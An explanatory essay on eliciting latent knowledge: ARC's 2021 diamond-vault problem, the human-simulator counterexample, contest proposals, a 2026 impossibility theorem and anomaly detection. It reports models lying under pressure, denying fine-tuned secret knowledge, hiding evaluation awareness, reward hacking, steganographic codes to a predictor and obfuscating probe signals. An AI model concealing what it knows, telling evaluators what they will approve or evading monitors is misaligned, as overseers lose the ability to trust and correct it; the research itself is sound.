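# Why research on eliciting latent knowledge produced no production training method

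## What latent knowledge is and what a production training method requires

Latent knowledge is information that an AI model encodes internally but may not state in its outputs. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report honestly what it internally represents as true, even when people cannot check the answer. The Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's research organisation, posed the problem in December 2021. Researchers have tried several approaches since then, but no developer has publicly documented using one to train a released model.

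A small, artificial case shows the gap between the information a model holds and the answers it gives. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, meaning that they continued its training on a small set of new examples. The set held 500 first-person questions on subjects such as health and lifestyle, with answers that suited a female user, though no text stated the user's gender. Further examples taught the model to deny having this information. When a user then asked "Just between us, what's my gender?", the model answered that it had no information about that, while the numbers in its middle layers pointed strongly to "female". The researchers picked this example for clarity. In a broader test, using two-choice questions whose right answer depends on gender, the fine-tuned model scored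 about as well as an unmodified copy whose prompt stated the gender.

Such a gap can arise without anyone planting a secret. In a talk that Gerlach announced as *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano gives the example of a model that predicts the next frame of a video. To predict well, the model may work out the positions and velocities of objects, but it outputs only the frame. A language model can be asked what it knows, but *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the AI research group EleutherAI, gives a reason not to rely on asking. A language model first learns to continue human text, and people often write false things, so the most likely continuation may not be true.

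### Not knowing, erring and misreporting

A model can give a wrong answer because it doesn't know the fact, because it knows the fact but makes a mistake, or because it knows the fact but doesn't report it. Here, "knows" means that something in the model separates the right answer from the wrong ones, and implies nothing about consciousness. The output alone often doesn't show which cause applies. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) points out that concealment and plain ignorance can lead to identical wrong answers.

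In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated ignorance from error by asking a model each trivia question six times. They recorded a lack of knowledge if the model never gave the right answer, and counted the fact as known if it gave the right answer every time. They then altered the prompts for the known facts. Mistral-7B had correctly answered that the Java Trench is in the Indian Ocean, but it answered the Pacific when the prompt opened with a request for factual and precise answers. The models got 4% to 24% of known facts wrong, depending on the model and the prompt. Adding an instruction to be factual despite any flaws in the text corrected 9% to 51% of these errors. It corrected about 3% at best where the model lacked the fact, as expected, since such a model needs an outside source or permission to abstain.

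Some errors persist even when a model is asked the same question many times. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three open models. On 9% of the questions, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations ranked the right answer above every wrong one, but the model never produced that answer.

Misreporting is the case that worries safety researchers most. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, distinguish the truth, the model's belief and the model's statement. They first elicit the statement with a prompt that pressures the model to say something false. Then they ask neutral questions about the same matter and take the answers as the model's belief if they are consistent. They count a statement that contradicts the belief as a lie. Among ten models from 2024 and early 2025, the share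 of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. In a wider set of 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so better scores on factual tests are weak evidence of honest reporting.

The MASK procedure needs a neutral prompt that elicits the model's belief. The full ELK problem also includes cases where no known prompt elicits the belief and nobody has a correct answer to check against.

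### Activations, probes and their scores

A language model turns each word or word fragment (a token) into a long list of numbers and recomputes the list at every layer. These lists are its activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation and estimates some property from it, such as whether a statement is true. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation x by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total z into a probability p:

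z = w·x + b,  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of several thousand, and the probe had weights w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. Here is the arithmetic for four statements with invented activations.

| Statement | Truth | Activation x | z | p (true) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | true | (1.5, 0.5) | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Lead floats on water | false | (0.2, 1.0) | −1.1 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
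| The Danube flows into the Black Sea | true | (0.6, 0.9) | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | false | (0.9, 1.1) | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

A loss function scores an output with one number, where lower is better, and training adjusts the weights to lower that number. If a probe gives a statement probability p of being true, the usual loss is −ln p when the statement is true and −ln(1 − p) when it is false. The average loss above is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a probe that always returns 0.5.

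Researchers usually grade probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (often just AUC). It equals the share of pairs, each with one true and one false statement, in which the true statement gets the higher score. The table contains four such pairs. The true statement about the Danube scores lower than the false one about Sydney, but the other three pairs are ranked correctly, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking. With a cut-off at p = 0.5, the same probe classifies just two of the four statements correctly.

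Some methods find w with less computation than lowering a loss step by step. Dingeto took multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly, subtracted the average activation of the wrong options from that of the right option, and averaged the differences across questions. The resulting direction scores each option of a new question. Other researchers had set up a model to withhold answers unless the prompt contained a password. On that model, a detector built this way distinguished withheld answers from answers the model had never learned with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.66 for a detector that used only the text.

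Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge with almost the same ranking measure. A model has it if some score computed from its internals ranks right answers above wrong ones more often than any score computed from its output probabilities. Their linear probe beat the best output-based score by a relative 40% on average, though the gain varied widely (57% for Gemma, 14% for Llama). But they trained the probe on labelled answers, so somebody already knew which ones were right. Contrast-consistent search tries to remove that dependence by fitting a probe without labels.

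A high AUROC shows that the activations contain something that correlates with truth on the test data, but it can be hard to tell what that something is. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied errors that come from strong but misleading associations, such as giving Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. On a Llama 3 model, detectors separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for errors with no such association behind them. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the internal states mainly track whether the model is recalling something. That is a problem for using such detectors as fact-checkers. The implication for ELK is less clear, because a model that has learned the wrong birthplace would be reporting honestly if it said Chicago, and a test against the facts would count a probe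 that agreed with it as wrong.

A gap between a model's probe results and its output does not prove concealment. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) compares probes for whether a model is under test with the model's own classifications. The smallest Llama 3.2 model had the best probe result of the eleven models (0.873), but its own answers were near chance (50.8%). It also often failed to return a usable answer, which looks more like weak instruction-following than concealment.

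A probe detects only what its designer chose to look for. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more open-ended method: one copy of a model describes an activation in words, a second copy rebuilds the activation from that description, and training rewards a close match. On 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the descriptions indicated that Claude was aware of being evaluated, though it almost never said so. The figure for ordinary conversations in the sample was less than 1%. Unlike in the gender example, nobody had trained the model to have this gap between what it was aware of and what it said. The descriptions sometimes include invented details, so Anthropic tries to corroborate them by other methods before trusting them.

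### How post-training works

Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then post-train it to be an assistant. Post-training commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning. In the open recipe that *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes, this stage applies the same next-token loss to pairs of a prompt and a response.

People find it easier to compare answers than to write ideal ones, so developers also collect judgements of which of two answers is better. They use these judgements to train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score r. In the standard version, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))). During reinforcement learning, the assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers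 more likely. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists among the weaknesses of this approach the narrow pool of people who supplied the comparisons. A popular variant, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the compared pairs.

In mathematics and code, a program can judge the output by matching the final answer or running the tests. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) says such checkable rewards are attractive because they remove a learned component that the model could game during training. But they cover only part of what an assistant does. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented post-training recipe, uses a learned reward model for open-ended quality, where no deterministic check exists.

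### What a new method needs to enter post-training

Production training relies on numerical scores for sampled answers, so a method for eliciting latent knowledge has to score every answer the model produces in training. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) explains that reward models require preference judgements and verifiable rewards require outcomes that a program can check. Neither is available for questions that people cannot judge. A linear probe can return a number for any input with almost no computation. Anthropic's text descriptions take hundreds of tokens per activation, which Anthropic says makes them impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

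The score also has to stay valid while a model is trained on it. A measure that tracks quality on ordinary answers can stop tracking it once an optimizer searches for answers that maximize the measure, a problem developers call reward hacking. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a field guide based on training runs on one or a few graphics processors, describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Developers can often patch an exploit they can see, as *Rufus-Air* does by lowering the reward for over-long answers, but they cannot see that a report is false when nobody can check it. Probes have a further problem because they read activations from the same network that training is changing. The loss can fall because the answers became more honest or because the representation moved away from the probe's direction. Dingeto acknowledges that a model trained to obfuscate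 its internal signal can defeat his own readout.

A new method also has to beat ordinary fine-tuning by enough to justify the extra engineering. A developer who has labels good enough to fit a probe can fine-tune the model on those labels instead and hope that honest answering carries over to harder questions. Papers often report gains over an easier baseline. Gekhman and colleagues improved accuracy by 12% in relative terms when they sampled many answers and let their probe pick one, but they compared this with the model's single most probable answer, decoded token by token. That comparison doesn't show what ordinary fine-tuning on the probe's labels would have achieved.

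### What counts as a production training method

A production training method is a training step that a developer documents as part of making a released model. This definition excludes two other uses of the same tools, steering at run time and monitoring. Steering changes a model's activations as it works and leaves its weights alone. When Dingeto used steering to test his readout, adding his direction at the tokens of a wrong option made Gemma choose that option 18.9% of the time, against 0.5% for random directions. In monitoring, a detector flags behaviour for people or other software to act on. Anthropic used its text descriptions in pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but this documented use on real products was not a training method. In a borderline case, the same tool helped Anthropic's researchers find training data that had made an early Opus 4.6 answer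 English questions in other languages, but the readings never served as a reward or a loss.

Published evidence can show that a developer uses a training method, but not that no developer does. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including whether a company discloses its training stages and the objective of each. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, although the indicators and the set of companies had also changed. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that most models are released without their training code, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data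 recipe that the standard definition of open source AI requires. The record therefore supports only the claim that no production method from this research is publicly documented, since a company could be training on probe readings today without outsiders knowing.

Three explanations for the missing method are worth testing, and more than one could be true. One is that nobody found a score to train on that honest reporting maximizes but dishonest or merely plausible answering does not. If so, the attempts should fail at the scoring step, or as soon as a model is trained to increase the score.

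Another possible explanation is how the Alignment Research Center framed the problem. It used a worst-case standard, under which a proposal fails if someone can describe one plausible way for training to go wrong. That could have turned effort away from methods that work most of the time, even though most production methods do no better. Evidence for this explanation would be methods with good average results that researchers dropped, or never developed, because of a hypothetical failure.

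Or there may have been little demand. Ordinary post-training might already draw out most of what developers and customers want from a model, so a working method would add too little to justify its cost. Evidence for this would be methods that work as claimed on test questions but fail to beat plain fine-tuning on the same labels.

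## The Alignment Research Center's 2021 problem and its search for a training objective

The Alignment Research Center posed the problem in a long report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) looked for a way to score answers during training so that an honest model would score better than a merely convincing one. They described how each of nine training strategies could fail, but ran no experiments. The Center announced the work in *ARC's first technical report* and described its main contribution as a set of possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem seems hard.

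### The guarded diamond

The running example is a vault with a diamond in it. The vault has a camera and many sensors and actuators, which are too complicated for a person to operate well, so an AI system operates them. The system's core is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People watch predicted videos and judge whether the outcome looks good. Another model learns to imitate those judgements. A search procedure then evaluates many action sequences, and the system carries out the one whose predicted video scores best.

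People judge each action sequence only by its video, so one that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, scores as well as one that stops the thief. More cameras would help for a while, but a capable enough system might find plans that get past all of them. The Alignment Research Center thought it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

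Still, if the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a thief has tampered with it, something in its computation must represent the tampering. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" therefore adds a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. People can then ask "Is the diamond still there?" If the answer is no while the video shows a diamond, they reject the plan without needing to understand how the trick worked.

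Christiano and colleagues demanded very high reliability, but only on straightforward questions like this one. A failure counts only if the model understands the question, its answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model has information showing that the answer is wrong. The problem excludes questions such as whether an object that a machine assembled atom by atom is really a strawberry.

The Alignment Research Center also required that a system with a reporter need about as much computation to train and run as the system without one, and do its original job about as well. If the honest version needs far more computation, somebody will build the other one to stay competitive. A production method would face much the same requirement.

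### Two reporters with the same loss

The obvious strategy, known as easy-to-hard generalization, is to fine-tune the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence and hope that it also answers honestly where people can't check. The Alignment Research Center found this plausible at first sight because the predictor already contains information about what is going on, and putting that information into words may be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

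To find out how a training objective could fail, the Alignment Research Center assumed that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which the probabilities of each variable depend on the variables that feed into it. The predictor might have one variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The person might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's pack".

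A direct translator finds the diamond among the predictor's positions and looks up which of the person's categories its position belongs to. A human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, runs them through a copy of the person's reasoning, and gives the answer the person would reach.

In these four invented cases, each reporter assigns a probability of 0.9 to the answer in its column. As with the probes in the previous section, the loss is −ln of the probability the reporter assigned to the label.

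| What happens in the vault | Person's answer from the video: still there? | Direct translator | Human simulator | Loss (translator / simulator) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trapdoor catches the robber | yes | yes | yes | 0.11 / 0.11 |
| The robber walks out holding the diamond | no | no | no | 0.11 / 0.11 |
| The robber tapes a photograph over the lens in full view, then takes the diamond | no | no | no | 0.11 / 0.11 |
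| The robber alters the camera feed without a visible trace, then takes the diamond | yes (wrong) | no | yes | no reliable label |

People can label the first three cases correctly, and on those the reporters are identical. Write T(x) and S(x) for the answers of the translator and the simulator in situation x, y for the label and ℓ for the loss on one example. Then

L(T) − L(S) = Σ [ℓ(T(x), y) − ℓ(S(x), y)] = 0 whenever T(x) = S(x) for every labelled x.

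A million more labels of the same kind would add the same amount to both reporters' total loss, so the loss can't determine which one training produces. That depends on the training procedure's inductive bias, its tendency to reach some solutions sooner than others that fit equally well.

The problem gets worse if the training data includes the fourth case. Somebody who trusts the video labels it "yes", which gives the direct translator a loss of 2.30 on that case while the simulator's loss stays at 0.11. When people make a mistake systematically, training therefore favours the reporter that copies it. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside because they thought careful labelling could handle it. For example, if an honest reporter needs only 10,000 examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable. Their main concern was that training could produce the human simulator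 even from perfect labels.

### Builder and breaker

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes its method as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker invents a test case that specifies how the predictor works internally and how people reason, and the builder names the reporter that training should produce in that case. The breaker then describes a bad reporter that would do as well in training. The builder can ask for more detail and try to show that the scenario contradicts itself or that training would find the good reporter. If the builder succeeds, the breaker needs a new case; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

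The breaker's counterexample only has to be consistent and physically possible, not likely. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" acknowledges that no real network consists of one tidy Bayes net, but says it would be strange if a reporter that worked on messy real predictors failed on a tidy one.

Christiano and colleagues defend this worst-case standard mainly on grounds of timing. A method that depends on AI systems being unable to outwit people could stop working soon after the systems overtake people in important fields. There might then be no time to develop another method, especially if progress is fast, and the failure might not appear in weaker models first.

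The other reasons are practical. Two people can play many rounds on paper in the time it takes to implement one strategy, and an ambitious goal reduces the number of candidates. The models of 2021 were also too weak to show some of these problems. That last reason is much weaker now. Anthropic found in 2026 that Claude often represented that it was being tested without saying so, and researchers can now study this gap between what a model represents and what it says in a working model.

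### Labels from people who know more

The simulator copies a person who watches the video, so one remedy is to take the labels from somebody who knows more than that person. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" first suggests a human operator who runs the vault by hand, tries to fool other people and then labels the result. If the camera software has a hundred weaknesses, for example, the operator might think of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and use number 9. An observer who checks 12, 17 and 90 would find nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer would then give wrong answers in training, but the direct translator wouldn't.

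The breaker responds with a better simulator. It uses the same human model of the world but searches it more thoroughly, checking all hundred weaknesses. It answers the operator's cases correctly, so its loss is again as low as the translator's. It fails only when the vault system uses something humans don't understand at all, such as an undiscovered effect in the camera's transistors.

The next proposal is to extend human understanding with AI help. Researchers had already suggested several ways to do this, such as debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and iterated amplification, in which people divide a hard task into parts that AI assistants can do. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes for the sake of argument that these techniques work perfectly, and still finds a counterexample. The predictor acquired its knowledge by gradient descent, which adjusts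 a network's weights to lower its loss, and nothing ensures that people with assistants can acquire the same knowledge with a similar amount of computation. The paper compares a successor to AlphaFold, the model that predicts how proteins fold, with a model that could explain to people why a protein folds as it does. The explaining model could well take far more computation to train. With limited computation, then, some of the predictor's knowledge may stay out of the labellers' reach, and a simulator of the best-informed labellers would pass every test.

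Even if this objection holds, AI help could still widen the range of questions people can label, perhaps by a lot, and "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" recommends pushing such techniques as far as possible in practice.

The last proposal about labels, imitative generalization, tries to close the cost gap. An optimizer searches directly for the change to people's model of the world that would let them predict best, so they don't have to wait for science to produce it. People then adopt the improved model and label with it. But the model that predicts best may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". The Alignment Research Center calls this an ontology mismatch, where a model's ontology is the set of things it uses to describe the world. Its researchers thought that people who studied such a model for long enough might recognize which parts of it correspond to familiar objects. But they couldn't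 describe a procedure for doing this that would work for any model, and without one the improved model doesn't solve the labellers' original problem.

### Penalties on the human simulator

The other strategies leave the labels alone and change what training minimizes. They add a term R that depends on some property of the reporter besides its answers:

total = question-answering loss + λ · R

The number λ sets how strongly training penalises R. If two reporters have equal losses, training should favour the one with the lower R, so the builder needs to choose an R that is reliably lower for the direct translator.

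Penalizing complexity favors the translator over the human simulator only if the translator is simpler, which depends on the predictor. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, but that model stays the same size as the predictor gets more detailed. The translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human concepts, but the dictionary gets longer as the predictor gets more detailed. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, the entry for "person in the room" is long.

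Christiano and colleagues work this out for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. In their example, the predictor tracks every cell, while the humans see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block and think in terms of a few kinds of object. The translator has to store the cell pattern behind every object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator stores only how the objects behave, so its length grows more slowly, and the penalty favors it when the objects are large enough.

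Penalizing **computation time** runs into the same problem as the predictor grows. With a predictor of 10^13 variables, the translator could take longer to look up an answer than to simulate a person. But the translator can reuse hard inferences the predictor has already made, and this advantage may grow too. The breaker has to suppose that the inferences in the training questions are easy for a simulated person, so that the saving never matters. Harder questions would not necessarily favor the translator, since an encrypted message in the footage, for example, would defeat both reporters equally. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* suggests that a clever dataset might still give the translator a decisive advantage, but leaves the question open.

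**Dependence on downstream variables** concerns the order in which the predictor computes things. Roughly, it computes whether a theft occurs first and the final video last. A human simulator needs the video, so it must read values from the end of the computation, whereas a translator can read the answer earlier. The penalty therefore counts all the computation used to produce the values a reporter reads, plus the reporter's own.

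A reporter scores better under such a penalty if it stops early, and the breaker uses this. The reporter could learn to answer "still there" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is there or that the person will believe it is. Suppose a robber first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the person is certain to believe the diamond is there, even though the theft is still undecided. The reporter answers "still there" at that point, without working out whether the theft happens.

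ARC also tried to penalize reporters that work with many predictors. The translator is tied to one predictor. If it tests whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, for example, rearranging the variables makes its answers meaningless. A human simulator needs only the video, so it works with any predictor that outputs one. The breaker's reporter avoids the penalty by memorizing a description of the intended predictor, making a quick spot check before each answer, and giving nonsense if the check fails, so that it works with only that predictor. This takes little extra memory if a few rules describe the whole predictor, as a few laws of physics describe a great many atoms.

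**Consistency checks** compare a reporter's answers across many situations. Suppose a type of action sequence has a 49% chance of corrupting the camera and a 1% chance of stopping the robber, so the diamond looks safe in about half of the predicted videos. A person who doesn't understand the actions would give each event a 1% chance, so the human simulator treats the two explanations as equally likely when the diamond looks safe. Overall, it reports tampering about 25% of the time and a successful defence about 25% of the time, but almost never both. Independent events with those frequencies would coincide about 6% of the time. The translator reports 49% and 1%, without a similar discrepancy, so a penalty on unexplained negative correlations would penalise the simulator.

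A bad reporter might learn which checks people apply and adjust its answers to pass them. ARC suspected that these adjustments could take little computation, because they depend mostly on the human model, which stays small while the predictor grows. But ARC called its argument "very far from watertight" and allowed that some consistency check might give honest reporting a large advantage. Contrast-consistent search, a label-free probe that other researchers published a year later, bases its training objective on a much simpler consistency condition.

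The counterexamples to the penalties on complexity and computation time require a predictor that is enormous compared with the human model. The counterexample to the penalty for many predictors also requires it to be simple to describe. Christiano and colleagues point out that a predictor can have both properties, as a detailed simulation of physics would. They didn't show that trained networks have both properties, and their rules didn't require them to.

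### The 2022 prize

The Center then turned the game into a contest. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a proposed training strategy and acknowledged that situations like the diamond's "may or may not come up in practice". *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, an essay encouraging people to enter, calls the set-up a "contrived hypothetical situation". An entry had to handle the counterexamples already published, but it didn't need experimental results and could win even if the Center then found a new counterexample.

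According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the first round brought 30 distinct proposals from 25 people, and eight people shared $70,000. The center's final figures were 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and no award came near the advertised maximum.

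Many entrants converged on similar ideas. One group tried to make the reporter useful to another AI system. *ELK contest submission*, a winning entry that Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar co-wrote, proposes a bottleneck in which the predictor has to make its predictions from the reporter's answers. A direct translator passes on everything that human concepts can express, so the predictor should get more of the information it needs and make better predictions than it would with a human simulator, which passes on only what a person would believe.

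The counterexample is steganography, the hiding of one message inside another. People don't know the answers to many questions, so a reporter can answer those in any pattern, including one that carries information to the predictor in a private code. Such a code could carry more information than honest answers would. The entry suggests penalizing the entropy of the answers, a measure of how unpredictable they are, to discourage arbitrary variation, but concedes that this doesn't deal with steganography in general.

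Another group took the opposite approach and looked for a reporter that doesn't help predict people. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains that a human simulator has to contain something like a description of human reasoning. An auxiliary model could try to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations, and the reporter would be penalized if the auxiliary model succeeded. Unlike the bottleneck, this idea scores the reporter's internal activity rather than its answers.

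Before the contest opened, the Alignment Research Center published a post that restated ideas by four other researchers, which its report didn't discuss, and gave one or two counterexamples for each. The contest then produced more candidate objectives than the report had, but the Center could still find a counterexample to every one.

### What the 2026 formalization proves

The argument about the two reporters remained informal until Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) restated it with causal influence diagrams in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. These diagrams are graphs with one node for each fact about the world, each decision and each score. An arrow means that one thing influences another, and an arrow from a fact to a decision means that the agent can see that fact when it decides.

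Their first example is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Somebody asks it whether the sun was shining, which nobody measured. The developers can score its answer only by what they observe, so the diagram has no arrow from the sunshine to the score.

The diagrams allow exact definitions. An answer about a variable Y is truthful if it gives the actual value of Y. It is honest if it gives the value that is most probable in the agent's own model, given what the agent observes:

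Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | observations) for every other value y′.

A football referee who follows linesmen with a 99% record is honest but not truthful when they get an offside call wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for an agent that is capable enough and sees enough to work out the right answer. Developers can therefore reward honesty by rewarding true answers when they can check them.

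To examine where that reward leads, the paper generalizes the human simulator to an evaluation simulator, an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluator would judge correct. It shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a pattern an agent can learn, then every agent fully capable at the training task is an evaluation simulator. The wrongly labelled fourth case in the table above is one such mistake. Besides adding noise, these errors mean that a dishonest agent earns the most reward.

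Their main theorem assumes an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. It shows that a training strategy may return the evaluation simulator if it is indifferent between equally capable agents, meaning that it might return any of the agents that do best in training. For example, suppose an agent learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. Predicting correctness and predicting the engineer's verdict work equally well on that data, but they give different answers when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

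The theorem's conclusion follows largely from its premise. If a strategy may return any top-scoring agent, and one of those agents is dishonest, then it may return a dishonest one. The proof adds that there is a dishonest agent among the top scorers whenever the evaluator is fallible somewhere outside the training data, which is true of every real evaluator. It doesn't establish how often training would return a dishonest agent, which could be nearly always or once in a million runs.

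In real training, gradient descent already favors some solutions over others, and each of the 2021 penalties was an attempt to add a useful bias. The theorem does not apply to those penalties or to any method that scores activations as well as answers. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution of their own, but they suggest interpretability methods, which examine a model's internals, as a source of feedback for future work. They also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, which removes the ontology mismatch that Christiano and colleagues regarded as a central difficulty.

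### Whether the worst-case standard kept out workable methods

Some of the evidence suggests that the worst-case standard held back usable strategies. Christiano and colleagues planned to begin testing in practice once something appeared to work on paper, but nothing did. The effect is clearer in the 2026 theorem. If the standard is certainty, no method that relies only on feedback about answers can meet it, however well it does on average, unless its training procedure happens to favour honest agents.

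In an appendix, the authors describe what they would do if they were handed a powerful AI system with little time to prepare. They would train many reporters with different penalties, data and architectures, and treat an action as suspect if any of them reported tampering. A faulty reporter most likely errs towards what a person would have said, so even a single alarming answer deserves attention. They would also add a small amount of very carefully labelled data, and deliberately tricky cases that people label with AI help. They thought it plausible that this approach would work in straightforward cases, but expected that it would almost certainly fail for models large enough to run their own learning or planning processes internally.

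They were also not very worried that real networks are messy. In a deliberately oversimplified example, they suggested that a method that works for tidy predictors with up to 10^9 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) might work for real networks with up to 10^12, because only part of a real network forms a single model of the world. They therefore expected some strategies to work for a while, but they focused on the point where those strategies would stop working.

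Most of the rejected strategies, however, were far from usable. The penalty on computation time needed a dataset that nobody knew how to build. The penalty on working with many predictors required optimizing an alternative predictor alongside the real one. ARC had no general definition of consistency for its consistency checks that would tolerate ordinary human error. It published pseudocode for the penalties, which other researchers could try, and wrote that even some of the simplest approaches remained largely unexplored and would probably play a part in any practical attempt.

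Fine-tuning on questions that people can answer with confidence was the first strategy the Alignment Research Center rejected, and the closest to usable. Developers do something very similar in the ordinary post-training of production models, even though the strategy failed in the builder's game.

Even the practical plan in the appendix uses its reporters to veto proposed actions, which makes them closer to a monitor than to a training signal for the model itself. The Alignment Research Center warned that the plan would fail if anyone trained the reporters to raise alarms, or to disagree with one another for the sake of diversity.

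On this evidence, the worst-case standard probably delayed experiments at one small organization, and it may have steered contest entrants towards arguments and away from measurements. Neither the report nor the contest shows any sign that someone abandoned a method with good average results. The lack of a dependable objective better explains why no production training method emerged. The researchers first thought the core of the problem was finding any loss at all that prefers the direct translator. By the end, they believed that several of their penalties did so in the simplest cases, and they were no longer sure that a fundamental obstacle existed. But each penalty worked only under conditions on the predictor that they could not verify in a trained network.

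Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of progress within a year that would change the picture at 25%. The approach that most excited the Center's researchers was also the vaguest. Both reporters can give consistent answers, but for different reasons. The translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's own structure is, while the simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that people would find coherent. A way to tell those reasons apart would provide a training objective. The Center had no definition of a "reason", and its later work on heuristic arguments and anomaly detection was largely an attempt to supply one.

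## The Alignment Research Center's later work on worst-case guarantees

After the contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) put almost all its effort into the vague idea its researchers liked best, examining the reasons behind a model's answers. Christiano described the new plan in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* in November 2022. People collect cases in which they trust that the diamond stayed in the vault. A detector then checks whether the network produces a new prediction of a safe-looking diamond in the same way it produced the predictions in the trusted cases. This plan doesn't require anyone to translate the predictor's internal state into human terms.

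### The normal reason for a safe-looking diamond

Suppose the predictor simulates physics in detail. In the trusted cases, its videos show the same diamond in the same place from frame to frame and from several angles. Something in the network's weights must produce this specific pattern across millions of pixels. In this predictor, the explanation is that a stable arrangement of atoms keeps reflecting light into the cameras in the same way.

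If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the predicted picture doesn't change, but the old explanation no longer covers it because the arrangement of atoms did change. The explanation also fails if the robber tampers with the cameras, since they no longer pick up that light. ARC argues that it fails even for a replica that is perfect down to the atom. Normally the atoms stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a huge disturbance happened to produce the same arrangement.

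A real network would probably have many reasons for predicting a safe-looking diamond. ARC's simplest version assumes separate reasons with frequencies p₁, p₂, …, p_N in the training data. Nobody knows which reasons are bad, but people prepare the data carefully enough to believe that the bad ones make up less than some small share ε. A set S of reasons is "plausibly good" if it accounts for nearly all the training cases:

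Σ p_k (over k in S) ≥ (1 − ε) · Σ p_k (over all k).

For a new case, the detector searches for the plausibly good set that explains the prediction worst. If any of these sets explains none of the prediction, the detector raises an alarm. The example below uses invented frequencies and ε = 0.1%.

| Why the diamond looks safe | Share of training cases | Can a plausibly good set omit this reason? | Verdict on a new case |
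|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | no | normal |
| A guard stops the robber | 9.94% | no | normal |
| The robber tampers with the cameras | 0.05% | yes | alarm |
| A trapdoor catches the robber | 0.01% | yes | alarm |

The detector catches the tampering, but it also flags the trapdoor, which does protect the diamond. ARC considered such false alarms a severe problem because people want a capable system partly for solutions they haven't seen before. A reader called Vaniver, commenting on Christiano's Alignment Forum post, objected that the typical important case looks like this one.

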